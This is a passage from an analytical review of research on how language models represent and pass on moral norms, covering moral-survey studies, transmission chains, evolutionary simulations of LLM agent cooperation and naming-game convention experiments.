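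An estimate of other people's morals is different from moral advice, but it can still change a norm if people copy a majority they know only from a chatbot, much as a skewed social media feed can. The errors can make countries look more or less alike, depending on their actual views. Overestimating a low score and underestimating a high one makes the gap look smaller, while the opposite errors make it look larger. "Stereotyping" therefore describes this result better than "homogenization."

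Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, does claim that language models homogenize moral views. He tested six openly downloadable models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each answered a 36-statement version of the same kind of questionnaire 50 times for each of 19 countries, with the country named in the prompt. Human populations differed most on authority, loyalty and purity, and the smaller Llama model flattened those differences. Münker concludes that models regress towards an average morality and represent Western countries better than others.

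His tables support less than that. They give an average distance between model and human answers for each model, from 0.82 for the smaller Qwen to 3.49 for the smaller Mistral. Two answers on a scale from 1 to 5 can't be more than 4 apart, but several of the country figures behind those averages exceed 4, such as 4.79 for the smaller Mistral on Egypt, so either the calculation or its description is wrong. Taken at face value, the same table puts the models slightly closer to the five African countries (1.42 on average) than to the five European ones (1.57), and much farther from Japan (2.97).

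A second table shows whether each model's answers changed with the country in the prompt. The smaller Mistral's answers didn't change reliably on 34 of the 36 statements. Those of the larger Mistral and both Qwen models did change on at least 32 of the 36, though they may have changed in the wrong direction. Giving the same answers for every country therefore looks more like a defect of some models than a property of them all.

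*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) reports that models tend to compress moral differences between cultures and align poorly with survey patterns. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that many earlier or smaller models show almost no correlation with human judgments, or even a negative one, while advanced models trained to follow instructions do substantially better, though still best for Western countries. Both results can be true because correlation doesn't measure how spread out the answers are. If five countries rate divorce at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and a model gives them 5, 5.5, 6, 6.5 and 7, the correlation is perfect even though the model's range is only a quarter as wide. Newer models could therefore rank countries correctly while still giving them nearly the same advice.

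### Whether models from different companies agree

If every company's model leaned toward the same moral views, people couldn't avoid that lean by switching chatbots. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is usually cited for the claim that models give much the same answers. The researchers took 100 open-ended requests from real users, such as writing a metaphor about time, and had each of 25 models respond to each request 50 times. They used a separate program to convert every response into a list of numbers, then scored how similar two responses were, with 1 as the maximum. Responses from the same model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

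The study hardly covers moral questions. Its 100 requests come from a collection of about 26,000, of which 58% ask for creative content and only 2.3% involve value-laden questions, 2.5% controversial ones and 3.5% philosophical ones. The main results combine all types of request.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, also object that the original study compared the models' responses only with responses to unrelated requests, a baseline that any two people answering the same question would exceed. They instead measured pairs of responses that answer the same request with different ideas, such as one metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. The median similarity of such pairs is 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceed 0.8, compared with 61% of pairs in one of the original tests. The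 models therefore do repeat themselves more than the shared request explains, but by a factor of about two to three, far less than the first comparison suggested. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* acknowledges that its comparison with unrelated requests is "not a matched baseline".

The objection matters even more for morals. A letter advising a family to tell a dying man the truth and one advising them to shield him from it would share a topic, a tone and most of their vocabulary. A similarity score could easily rate the letters as close even though they give opposite advice, so a study of moral agreement has to compare verdicts. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) partly does this by eliciting value judgments from models by most major providers and analyzing how those judgments vary. Other researchers have extracted the rules that 21 models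 use to assign reputations.

Testing whether models are less varied than people requires asking people the same questions, which has become difficult because participants may use language models to answer. Schaeffer and colleagues found river metaphors in 80% of the models' responses about time, but people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may be reproducing a human habit. The researchers tried a small pilot with paid participants but abandoned it as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), which compares the morals that people and models draw from stories in several languages, had the same problem. Its researchers told participants not to use AI but still had to discard some of the supposedly human morals. This problem will also affect evidence about the loss of variety in human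 writing.

### What repeated retelling does to a text

Surveys show what a model answers when nobody gives it an opinion to pass on. Transmission chains are a better method for studying how a model passes on opinions. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) compares a transmission chain to the children's game of telephone, because each participant receives what the last one produced and reproduces or modifies it for the next.

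The method is useful because it makes small biases visible. Suppose researchers rate a text from 0 to 10 for how strongly it favors telling dying patients the truth, and each retelling moves the rating a tenth of the way towards 7. After n retellings, the rating is

7 + (starting rating − 7) × 0.9ⁿ.

One retelling moves a text's score from 2 to 2.5, a change few readers would notice. After 20 retellings, that text scores 6.4 and a text that started at 9 scores 7.2, so the gap between them has shrunk from seven points to less than one. A test of single outputs would have shown only that the model barely changes the text.

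In an early study with language models, *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield (2023) gave ChatGPT material from earlier chains with people. ChatGPT favored much the same content that people do, including negative information and details that fit gender stereotypes. Acerbi and Stubbersfield warn that the model's biases could magnify human ones. In a chain that alternates between people and models, both would favor similar content.

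In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) built transmission chains of language models, with no human participants, and looked for attractors in Sperber's sense. Toxicity had stronger attractors than length. Of the properties they measured, toxicity is the closest to a moral one, since what counts as an insult depends on norms. But a model can remove the insults from a message without changing its moral advice, or change the advice and keep the insults.

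*Lost Before Translation* (2026) runs much longer chains of 100 retellings, then has people read either the original or the final version. Readers found the retold texts more polished and more credible, even though the texts had lost factual information, variety of perspective and emotional force. This is worrying for norms, because readers have less reason to question a text just when it has lost its dissenting views. Few family messages pass through 100 models in a row, though, and someone who gets a strangely smooth letter can ask the sender what they meant. Long unbroken chains are more likely where AI agents write to each other, or where developers train models on the output of earlier ones.

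The instructions may also cause some of the drift, because relaying a message accurately is a different task from just relaying it. Attributing a change to the model itself therefore requires a control that varies the instructions. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) does this by running the same telephone game under three sets of instructions, one of which never mentions accuracy. It uses 20 starting texts, with 15 retellings per chain and five runs for each text.

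Studies of these chains measure toxicity, length, facts, perspectives and feeling, but not whether a moral rule survives. The closest evidence comes from *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026), which describes cultural values drifting towards American ones in the output of early GPT-3, a model several generations old. A cheap and direct test would start some chains with the advice "tell him" and others with "wait until he asks", in several languages, and count how many still give the same advice at the end.

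### How far the answers depend on the question

All the survey results assume that a model has a fairly stable tendency that a questionnaire can detect. Oh and Demberg (2025) give a reason to doubt this in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*. They re-examined tasks in which a model chooses between two options in a moral dilemma and found that changing the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered the answers. They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgments "cannot be upheld".

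*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study that found other, more regular quirks. Models favored inaction in moral dilemmas and tended to answer "no" more often than "yes", even when the two versions of a question were logically equivalent. A leaning towards "no" might explain some of gpt-4o-mini's strictness about bribes and fare-dodging, but it can't explain why the same model was too lenient about political violence.

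A choice between two labeled options is a less robust format than a ten-point scale. Vicario and colleagues averaged over repeated answers, which reduces random variation but not any bias that the wording introduces every time. Repeating the survey with several paraphrases of each question and with newer models would show how much of the pattern persists. Both gpt-4o-mini and the GPT versions that Zewail and colleagues tested are now old.

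A conversation also usually gives the model more information than a questionnaire does. Vicario and colleagues told their model to answer without comment, and it replied with a number. Somebody who needs advice is more likely to write that her father is dying, that her mother has forbidden the doctors to tell him and that the family is Catholic. The model can take these details into account, ask what the father would want, or lay out both sides and recommend nothing. A questionnaire score might still predict which way the advice leans when the user gives few details. To test this, researchers would have to score the same model on the questionnaire and on realistic conversations in the same language, then compare the scores.

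## Simulated generations of AI agents and the evolution of cooperation

Researchers simulate generations of AI agents to study what happens when many copies of a model interact and the more successful ones serve as examples for the next batch. The agents play a game for points, the program removes the low scorers, and new agents learn from those that remain. A slight tendency in the model might disappear over the generations, or it might grow as it does in a transmission chain, and the model's answers to a questionnaire don't show which will happen. Most of this work is about cooperation, which is hard to sustain according to theory and easy to measure with a score.

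### One generation

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reports the experiment that researchers often compare later studies with. It uses a version of the donation game in which a donor chooses how many units to give up and the recipient gets twice as many. Twelve agents running on the same language model read the rules. They learn that their goal is to finish with as many units as possible and that the best half will survive, and each writes a one-sentence strategy. Everyone starts with 10 units. In each round, the program pairs the agents as donor and recipient, and the roles swap in the next round. The game lasts 12 rounds, but the agents don't know that, so they can't plan to stop giving at the end.

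Suppose Anna has to decide how much to give Ben. She sees what share of his units Ben gave in the previous round, what share his recipient had given the round before that, and what share that agent's recipient had given one round earlier. This is just enough to tell a miser from someone who refused to help a miser. Vallinder and Hughes also write that no agent meets the same partner twice, so that nobody can simply return a favor. With 12 rounds and only 11 possible partners, that can't be strictly true, but the donor's prompt doesn't list who has helped her.

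At the end, the six richest agents survive and six newcomers replace the rest. Each newcomer reads the survivors' strategies and final scores, and modifies this advice to form its own strategy. The new group of twelve then plays, and so on for ten generations.

The scores exaggerate differences in generosity because gifts compound. If every agent gave away 40% of its units each time it was the donor, the average at the end would be about 172 units. At 60% it would be about 931, more than five times as much, and if everyone always gave everything it would reach the maximum of 30,720.

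### How the models differed

Vallinder and Hughes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o. Their main results come from five runs per model, and a supplement adds ten more for Claude. Only the Claude societies reliably grew richer over the generations. All five GPT-4o societies declined, although they gave so little at first that the absolute change was tiny. The Gemini societies varied, and several improved for a while before cooperation crashed. In the best run for each model, average donations rose by 4.35% per generation for Claude and 1.23% for Gemini, and fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since replaced these models several times, so the results are weak evidence about the models they sell today.

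The strategies changed along with the scores. One first-generation Claude agent planned to open with 40% and then give the average of the three gifts it could see, but never less than 10% or more than 70%. A tenth-generation Claude agent opened with 60%. After that it gave most weight to the recipient's own last gift, added 8 points if the gifts in the chain were rising, subtracted 8 if they were falling, and added a bonus of 5 if all three had been above 60%. Vallinder and Hughes see growing complexity as a sign of cultural evolution. Some of that complexity has no effect, though, such as the tenth-generation strategy's rule for what to do after round 15, which the game never reaches.

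By contrast, a tenth-generation GPT-4o agent opened by giving 6% and after that gave only to recipients whose chain of gifts averaged at least 25%. If every agent followed this strategy, each would see an opening gift of 6% and give nothing for the rest of the game.

Two of Claude's five main runs failed to develop cooperation. The first generation gave 44% and 47% on average in those runs, compared with 50%, 53% and 54% in the three that succeeded. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation can't develop if initial generosity is below some threshold. These societies would then resemble the two conformist towns, whose starting shares decided where they ended up. But five runs are weak evidence for a threshold, because even if initial generosity made no difference, the two least generous starts would be the two failures one time in ten.

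Reputation seems to matter. When Vallinder and Hughes let donors see only the recipient's last gift, the rise in cooperation was weaker for Claude and disappeared for Gemini. The longer chain of past gifts may help agents judge whether a refusal was justified, but it may also just show them how generous the society is overall. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

### Punishment that hardly anyone used

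In a second version of the game, a donor could also spend some units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. This option helped the Claude societies, made little difference to the GPT-4o societies and badly hurt the Gemini societies. Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters, GPT-4o agents in 1.65% and Claude agents in 0.06%. Each unit a punisher spends removes three from the society, so it isn't surprising that the Gemini societies got poorer.

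Claude agents punished less than once per run on average, so punishment itself can hardly have caused the improvement. The threat of punishment might have, since every agent read in its prompt that others could punish it. In Henrich and Boyd's model, too, punishers rarely need to punish once nearly everyone complies. The gain might also be partly luck, because the Claude runs differed widely even without punishment. Vallinder and Hughes call the increase substantial in one place, but elsewhere write that punishment "appears to somewhat increase" resources.

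### Newer models in a different game

Zúñiga Bolívar (May 2026) compared newer models from the same three companies. The study extends a Prisoner's Dilemma experiment that Willis, Du and colleagues ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, 2025). In this game, two players who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0.

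Willis and colleagues asked each model to write 25 strategies for each of three attitudes (aggressive, cooperative and neutral) and had GPT-4o turn them all into computer code. They then filled a population of 12 with agents of the three attitudes. Every agent played every other for 1,000 rounds, drawing a strategy at random from those written for its attitude. The program then chose one agent to copy, with a probability proportional to its points, and the copy replaced an agent picked at random. This procedure, which biologists call a Moran process, repeated until all 12 agents had the same attitude. The strategies were never rewritten, so only selection and chance could change the population.

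Zúñiga Bolívar ran the process 500 times per condition, compared with 100 for Willis and colleagues. The table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over. Each range covers three ways of asking for a strategy: a direct request, a story about something like a trade negotiation, and a direct request after which the model criticizes and revises its work. An even start has four agents of each attitude, and an aggressive start has eight aggressive agents out of 12. In the columns with errors, each move has a 10% chance of flipping.

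| Model | Even start | Even start, errors | Aggressive start | Aggressive start, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance alone | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 13–19% | 16–28% | 35–66% | 59–63% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4–16% | 15–37% | 36–50% | 41–61% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2–12% | 14–31% | 22–46% | 52–66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2–23% | 24–29% | 12–59% | 60–64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2–24% | 20–40% | 24–65% | 61–77% |
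| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14–27% | 31–36% | 36–62% | 63–70% |

Without errors, aggressive agents again took over less often than chance would predict, for every model, old or new, and from either starting condition. Errors helped them in both old and new models. Willis and colleagues suggest that this is because an occasional defection can then pass for an accident, which makes it less clear whether to retaliate.

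Zúñiga Bolívar's main result is that the cooperative attitude won most often in ten of twelve combinations of model and request. This means less than it seems to, because neutral strategies cooperate almost as readily as cooperative ones. A population that starts with equal numbers of each attitude therefore already has eight agents out of twelve that readily cooperate, and whether the cooperative or the neutral attitude wins is often close to chance.

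The ranking of companies differed between the two games. Claude did best and GPT-4o worst in the donation game, while GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the new models in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Zúñiga Bolívar takes this as a hint that a model's generation matters as well as its maker. But the game changed too, so it is unclear which change was responsible. A hoped-for improvement in resistance to errors is also unconfirmed. Errors reduced cooperative wins by an average of 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 13 for its predecessor, but the difference between the two studies is within sampling error.

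In runs with an aggressive start and errors, aggression won more often than chance in three of the twelve combinations, all of which used Gemini models (Zúñiga Bolívar counts two). Zúñiga Bolívar finds that the company behind the model correlates most strongly with the outcome, but warns that this doesn't isolate the company as the cause, partly because each company's model wrote the code for its own strategies.

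The wording of the request mattered about as much. From an aggressive start without errors, aggression took over in 12% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs after the direct request and in 59% after self-criticism. However, the revised strategies were much less aggressive, although they were still labelled "aggressive". Aggressive agents with the original strategies earned 1 point per round against each other, the lowest possible result for a pair. With the revised strategies they earned 2.43, not far from the 3 points of full cooperation.

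The games so far involve two agents at a time, and larger groups seem to cooperate less. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who choose a model and tell it to be either selfish or collective-minded, and who tend to copy the choices of users with higher payoffs. In one of their three games, each contribution doubles and the group divides the total equally. In this game, 40% of users in groups of 4 ended up with the collective instruction, compared with 11% in groups of 64. The groups of 64 scored 4% on a scale from the worst possible outcome to the best.

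Willis and colleagues think that small groups do better because some of them consist entirely of cooperators, who then outscore everyone else. If half of all users are cooperative, about one in 16 groups of 4 will be all cooperators, but practically no groups of 64 will be. Contributors also get back half of what they put in when the group has 4 members, but only a thirty-second when it has 64. GPT-5.4 Mini was very cooperative in pairs, yet it supplied the selfish strategies that came to dominate the large groups in this game. A model's cooperativeness in one setting is therefore a poor guide to how a population of its users will behave in another.

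### Selection or rewriting

In the donation game, half the population rewrites its strategy in every generation, whereas no agent does so in the Moran process. This rewriting makes the rise in Claude's generosity hard to interpret. Generosity may have risen because generous agents with good judgment ended up richer and survived. It may also have risen because Claude tends to make advice more generous when asked to modify it.

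Suppose a generation gives 50% on average, its survivors give 51%, and the newcomers who read the survivors' advice give 55%. The next generation is half survivors and half newcomers, so it gives 53%. Selection accounts for 1 of the 3 points gained, and the newcomers' rewriting of the advice accounts for the other 2. If survivors had been picked at random, giving would still have risen. Rewriting works like one of Sperber's attractors, since it pulls strategies towards a particular form whether or not that form is advantageous.

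Vallinder and Hughes raise this possibility themselves. They observe that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and that new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Their evidence for selection is weaker. In six of the ten generations in the best Claude run, survivors were more generous than the agents that dropped out, but a fair coin gives six or more heads in ten tosses 38% of the time. In the best GPT-4o run, survivors were more generous in two generations. Each count comes from a single run chosen for its high score.

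A third explanation, besides blind rewriting and survival, is that newcomers reason their way to more generous strategies. They have the goal of the game and each survivor's earnings, from which a capable model could infer that generosity is profitable when others return it. People do something similar when they copy a successful neighbor and improve on what he does. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to rerun the donation game with randomly chosen survivors, once with their scores shown and once with them hidden.

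### A neutral condition

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues built such a control into an experiment on a different trait, published in October 2026 as *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They note that Vallinder and Hughes's design could not rule out a bias in the rewriting. In the new experiment, twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before each task. They didn't know the payment rule, got no feedback and had no memory, which excludes the third explanation.

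Each agent starts with a balance of 1,000 and earns 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer costs 500, so three wrong answers in a row bankrupt a new agent. In the other, wrong answers carry no penalty, but every token (a word or piece of a word) that the agent writes costs 1. To replace each bankrupt agent, the program picks one of the five most profitable agents and has Claude rewrite its prompt "with variation". The neutral condition has no money. The program removes two random agents per round and replaces them by rewriting the prompts of random others, so success has no effect on which agents get copied.

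Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times, with these averages.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Market that fines errors | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Market that charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Accuracy rose by 29 points in the neutral condition, which had no selection, and by 57 points in the market that fines errors. Without the neutral condition, anyone running that market would have credited selection with all 57 points. With ten runs, the 29-point rise is not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and Pilgrim and colleagues say only that they can't rule out some bias in the rewriting.

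Pilgrim and colleagues compared the final rounds of each market with the neutral condition and attributed three of the four changes to selection: the rise in accuracy in one market, and the fall in both accuracy and tokens in the other. They could not attribute the rise in tokens to selection, because token use also rose in the neutral populations. The agents' ancestry also suggests selection. In eight of the ten runs of the token market, but in none of the neutral runs, every agent in the last round descended from a single founder.

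In the token market, selection also reduced accuracy, which had no price. Because longer outputs cost more money, prompts came to contain lines such as "Silence is mandatory", and agents that don't write out their working get long multiplications wrong. Norms could be lost in a similar way. If companies copied whichever negotiating agents were cheapest to run, and explaining one's reasons took many words, the habit of giving reasons could die out even if nobody objected to it.

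Sonnet 4.6's apparent tendency to make arithmetic prompts more thorough is not evidence that Claude 3.5 Sonnet made strategies more generous in the donation game. But it does show that a model's rewriting may shift text in a consistent direction even without selection. A rise over generations therefore can't be attributed to selection until someone has measured how much of it occurs without selection.

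### Voting on rules for a shared lake

The agents in these experiments never agree on a rule, but Gupta, Zhong and colleagues let agents vote on one in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (October 2025). Their study builds on GovSim (Piatti and colleagues, 2024), a simulation in which AI agents talk, reflect and draw on a shared resource, such as the fish in a lake. GovSim's agents cooperated more when a prompt spelled out what would happen to the lake if everyone overfished. They also knew how their actions determined their payoffs, whereas Gupta and colleagues had their agents learn this from experience, reasoning that people usually have to.

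Ten simulated villagers fish from a lake that holds up to 300 fish. A villager's catch depends on her effort, from 0 to 1, and on how many fish are left. Stocks recover fastest when the lake is half full. At that level, the rich version of the lake regrows 45 fish per round, or 4.5 per villager, and the harsh version regrows only 15. Villagers must eat to survive. The simulation ends when the stock collapses, when the first villager starves, or after 50 rounds.

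In each round, an agent chooses its effort and may reduce one villager's payoff as punishment. It then updates its personal strategy, proposes a policy for the community and votes on the proposals. In the next round, everyone sees the exact text of the winning policy. Agents start with a slogan, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" for altruists or "Take as much as you can before others do" for selfish agents.

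Gupta and colleagues first tested this design with simple programs in place of language models. The programs learn by payoff-biased copying, in which each one meets another at random and adopts its effort and beliefs with a probability that rises with the gap between their payoffs. When the researchers switched punishment off after 15 rounds, cooperation faded and the stock ran down faster. The paper's list of parameters sets the cost of punishing at zero, which removes the second-order free-rider problem that makes punishment puzzling.

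The language models read about other villagers' efforts and payoffs and may adjust their own efforts, rather than copying strategies automatically. In the harsh lake, societies of the larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o) lasted longer when they started as altruists, while smaller models collapsed early regardless of their slogans. In the rich lake, altruists running on smaller models sometimes fished so little that they starved. DeepSeek-R1 did best there and often reached the 50-round limit, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o usually lasted about 30 rounds.

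In one DeepSeek-R1 society, the villagers first voted for maximum effort from everyone. By round 10 they had cut the effort level to 0.6. By round 40 their policy called for each villager to contribute part of its earnings to a common fund, and by round 50 it set a strict range for effort, penalties for leaving that range and special support for two struggling villagers. This is closer to a moral norm than anything in the donation game, because the villagers had a shared rule and a means of punishing those who broke it.

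To find out which mechanism mattered, Gupta and colleagues tested three of the models without the vote, without information about other villagers' success, and without both. Societies with neither mechanism lasted 16 rounds on average, compared with 18 for those that could only learn from successful neighbors and 27 for those that could only vote. Learning from successful neighbors is risky because the villager with the biggest catch may be the one emptying the lake. Voting alone sometimes worked better than having both mechanisms, especially when agents started out selfish. But it didn't work for every model. With only the vote, GPT-4o societies lasted about 17 rounds, compared with about 32 for the other two models.

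The agents' norms at the end of a run also depended more on which model they ran on than on whether they had started altruistic or selfish. Models from the same company tended to be similar in how uniform their villagers' norms were and how closely those norms matched the group's norm.

### From AI populations to human norms

These simulations are most informative about AI agents that people deploy and revise in a similar way. Vallinder and Hughes suggest treating a new generation as the point when users with disappointing agents switch to a set-up that has worked for others. Companies could easily do this, and a simulation can show them in advance that a habit which looks harmless in one agent will spread or cause trouble among hundreds. A few failures are also enough to refute a sweeping claim, and the GPT-4o societies show that not every capable language model develops human-like cooperation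 within ten generations.

The results also support the idea that AI systems can participate in the evolution of norms, at least among themselves. Replacing one model with another, under the same rules and prompts, changed how the population came to behave.

The runs are much weaker evidence about how human norms change, because the models learned from human writing about reciprocity, reputation and these very games. Willis and colleagues found that even when they disguised the Prisoner's Dilemma as a diplomatic or commercial problem, the models seemed to recognize its structure and applied textbook strategies. A Claude society that comes to reward givers and refuse to give to misers may be reproducing a norm that people developed long ago, so its success can't show how a population without that norm would arrive at it.

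Twelve copies of one model also vary less than twelve people would. The copies share their biases, so if one tends to turn "moderate" into "generous", the other eleven will too. People in a town have different temperaments and upbringings, so one family's odd reading of a custom may cancel out another's. Rewriting is therefore probably a stronger force in these societies than in a town.

The experimenters also decided who gets copied and why. They had the top half survive, or made imitation depend on payoffs, and they told the agents in the donation game to finish with as many units as possible. An agent that gives under those instructions does so to increase its own total. Someone who tells her dying father the truth, even though it causes a quarrel with the whole family, isn't acting for gain, and she is unlikely to give up the practice because another family in a similar situation ended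 up with more money. People also follow the majority, imitate those they admire and fear blame, and these experiments mostly leave such motives out.

Gupta and colleagues' results are a reason for caution. Their simple programs reproduced several known findings about human cooperation, but the language models didn't always behave like the programs. For example, mixed groups of altruists and selfish agents did best in the rich lake when the agents were programs, but not consistently when they were language models, which tended to stick to the norm they started with. Nobody can say whether people behave more like the programs or the language models until people play the same game under the same rules.

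## Simulated conventions: how AI agents settle on a norm and overturn it

Agents in the donation game must give something up to cooperate, but many conventions, such as driving on the left, require no sacrifice. Researchers study these simpler cases with the naming game, in which two agents earn points for choosing the same word, whichever word it is. The game shows how a population comes to share one convention and how many dissenters it takes to replace it.

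### The naming game, round by round

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli ran the game with language models in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). In the main version, a program repeatedly picks two of 24 agents at random. Each reads a record of its last five games, then chooses one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points; otherwise, both lose 50. The prompt describes a game between two players and never mentions a population, so no agent is trying to bring about general agreement.

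Agents don't automatically agree on a convention, as an example with four agents and two letters, Q and M, shows. In round 1, Anna and Carla choose Q, while their partners Ben and David choose M, so everyone loses points. After a failed first game, agents running on Llama 3.1 switched to their partner's letter 97% of the time. If all four switch, Anna and Carla choose M in round 2, and Ben and David choose Q. Anna now meets David and Ben meets Carla, so everyone fails again. If agents always switched after a failure and never after a match, the four would never agree, because two agents that fail trade letters, so there are always two agents on each letter.

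But Llama 3.1's choices depend on both games, which breaks the deadlock. Flint Ashery and colleagues measured how often the model chooses each letter after each likely history. The figures for these four agents are as follows.

| Agent | Round 1 | Round 2 | Chance of choosing M in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Chose Q, partner chose M | Chose M, partner chose Q | 0.549 |
| Ben | Chose M, partner chose Q | Chose Q, partner chose M | 0.848 |
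| Carla | Chose Q, partner chose M | Chose M, partner chose Q | 0.549 |
| David | Chose M, partner chose Q | Chose Q, partner chose M | 0.848 |

On average, 2.8 of the four agents will choose M in round 3, up from two. Suppose everyone but Carla chooses M, and Anna meets Ben. They match, and since agents generally keep a letter that has just produced a match, both will now choose M fairly reliably.

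All four models that Flint Ashery and colleagues tested reached consensus. Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so within 15 rounds of 24 pairings each, while Llama 2 took longer. Populations of 200 agents reached consensus in about as many rounds, and populations choosing among all 26 letters also reached it.

### How a population can favor a letter that its members don't

Over many runs, some letters won much more often than others, even though every letter carried the same reward, and the favorites differed between models. Some of this came from the agents' opening moves. With the whole alphabet available, most agents opened with A, and A won. But when the choice was between Q and M, M tended to win even though none of the four models showed a statistically reliable preference in its opening move. Llama 3.1, for example, opened with M in 50.8% of 10,000 tests, which is within the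 range of chance.

The table shows where the preference for M comes from. All four agents have failed twice, and each has chosen both letters once and seen partners choose both once. Ben and David, whose partners last chose M, switch to M 85% of the time. Anna and Carla, whose partners last chose Q, switch to Q only 45% of the time. A neutral agent would switch equally often in both cases. Averaged over the eight histories that Flint Ashery and colleagues list, the chance of choosing M in the third game is 56.3%, and agents that have failed twice account for nearly four fifths of the excess over 50%. Matching magnifies the preference, because two agents that each choose M 56.3% of the time will match on M 32% of the time and on Q 19% of the time, which gives M 62% of the matches.

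Flint Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias and conclude that developers should test groups of agents as well as single ones. But the probabilities in the table describe how one agent responds to a given history, so tests of single agents could also have found the bias if they had included enough histories. A test of the opening move alone would miss it. Moral questionnaires usually have this limitation because they ask a model a question with no prior conversation. A model that gives balanced first answers about whether to tell people they are dying might still favor one side after a user has disagreed with it twice.

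In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found that interaction between agents can amplify a model's bias, introduce a new one or override an existing one, and that the effect of group size is non-linear. A trial with ten agents may therefore be a poor guide to what a thousand would do.

### Whether the models already knew the game

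As in the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, the models may have recognized the game. Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that the agents may be reproducing known results. They showed the rules to 14 models and asked what the set-up resembled. Most models recognized a coordination game and said that the best move after a match is to repeat it. A smaller number, though still many, predicted that everyone would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation's code narrows an agent's options to the last matched name, which makes further matches on that name more likely.

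Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that this narrowing is a standard part of the naming game and works the same way for every name. They also asked several models whether they were facing one opponent or a population, and every answer was one opponent. A player who believed that would stick with the first letter that worked, so different pairs would settle on different letters. An agent also can't predict which letter will win just from knowing the game.

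The reply is convincing about the choice of letter, because the models can't have learned from a textbook that M should beat Q, but it is less convincing about convergence, which agents could reach partly by applying a strategy from their training data. The arbitrary letters partly protected the experiment from the models' prior knowledge. An experiment on moral norms can't have that protection, because a model has been trained on thousands of opinions about whether to lie to the dying, and a population of its copies could agree on an answer without negotiating.

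### Overturning an established convention

A committed minority is a set of agents that keep to one convention whatever the others do. Flint Ashery and colleagues started with populations whose agents remembered only matches on one letter, then introduced a committed minority that always chose the other letter. Once the minority was large enough, all the other agents switched to its letter.

The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention depended on the model and on which letter was already established. In one Llama 3 case it was 2%, or one agent in a population of 48. In a Llama 2 case it was 67%, a majority. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. In a laboratory experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%, so the human figure is a poor guide to AI populations.

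*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) examined how a convention's resistance to being overturned depends on its rival. The study used four AI models and several sets of conventions, including colors, shapes and words for emotions, and predicted the behavior of large populations with a mathematical model. A convention that withstands one challenger may give way easily to another, so its entrenchment can only be judged relative to a particular rival. For some pairs of conventions, a small group can move a population from the first to the second, while even a majority might struggle to move it back.

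A population that resists a direct change to a new convention may still get there by adopting an intermediate one first, though Flint and colleagues found such routes to be uncommon, and the intermediate convention can itself become entrenched. For example, a town that hides terminal diagnoses from patients might refuse to tell all of them but agree to tell those who ask. It might then find it easier to accept telling every patient, or it might go no further. Flint and colleagues point to a human study of whether an intermediate practice could help shift the norm of female genital cutting in Somalia. They call the parallel only suggestive, because the conventions in their own study all offer equal rewards, whereas real norms differ in how much harm they do.

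### The same games, with people as the yardstick

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve models on five kinds of game with published human results. All the models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so the findings may not hold for the most capable systems.

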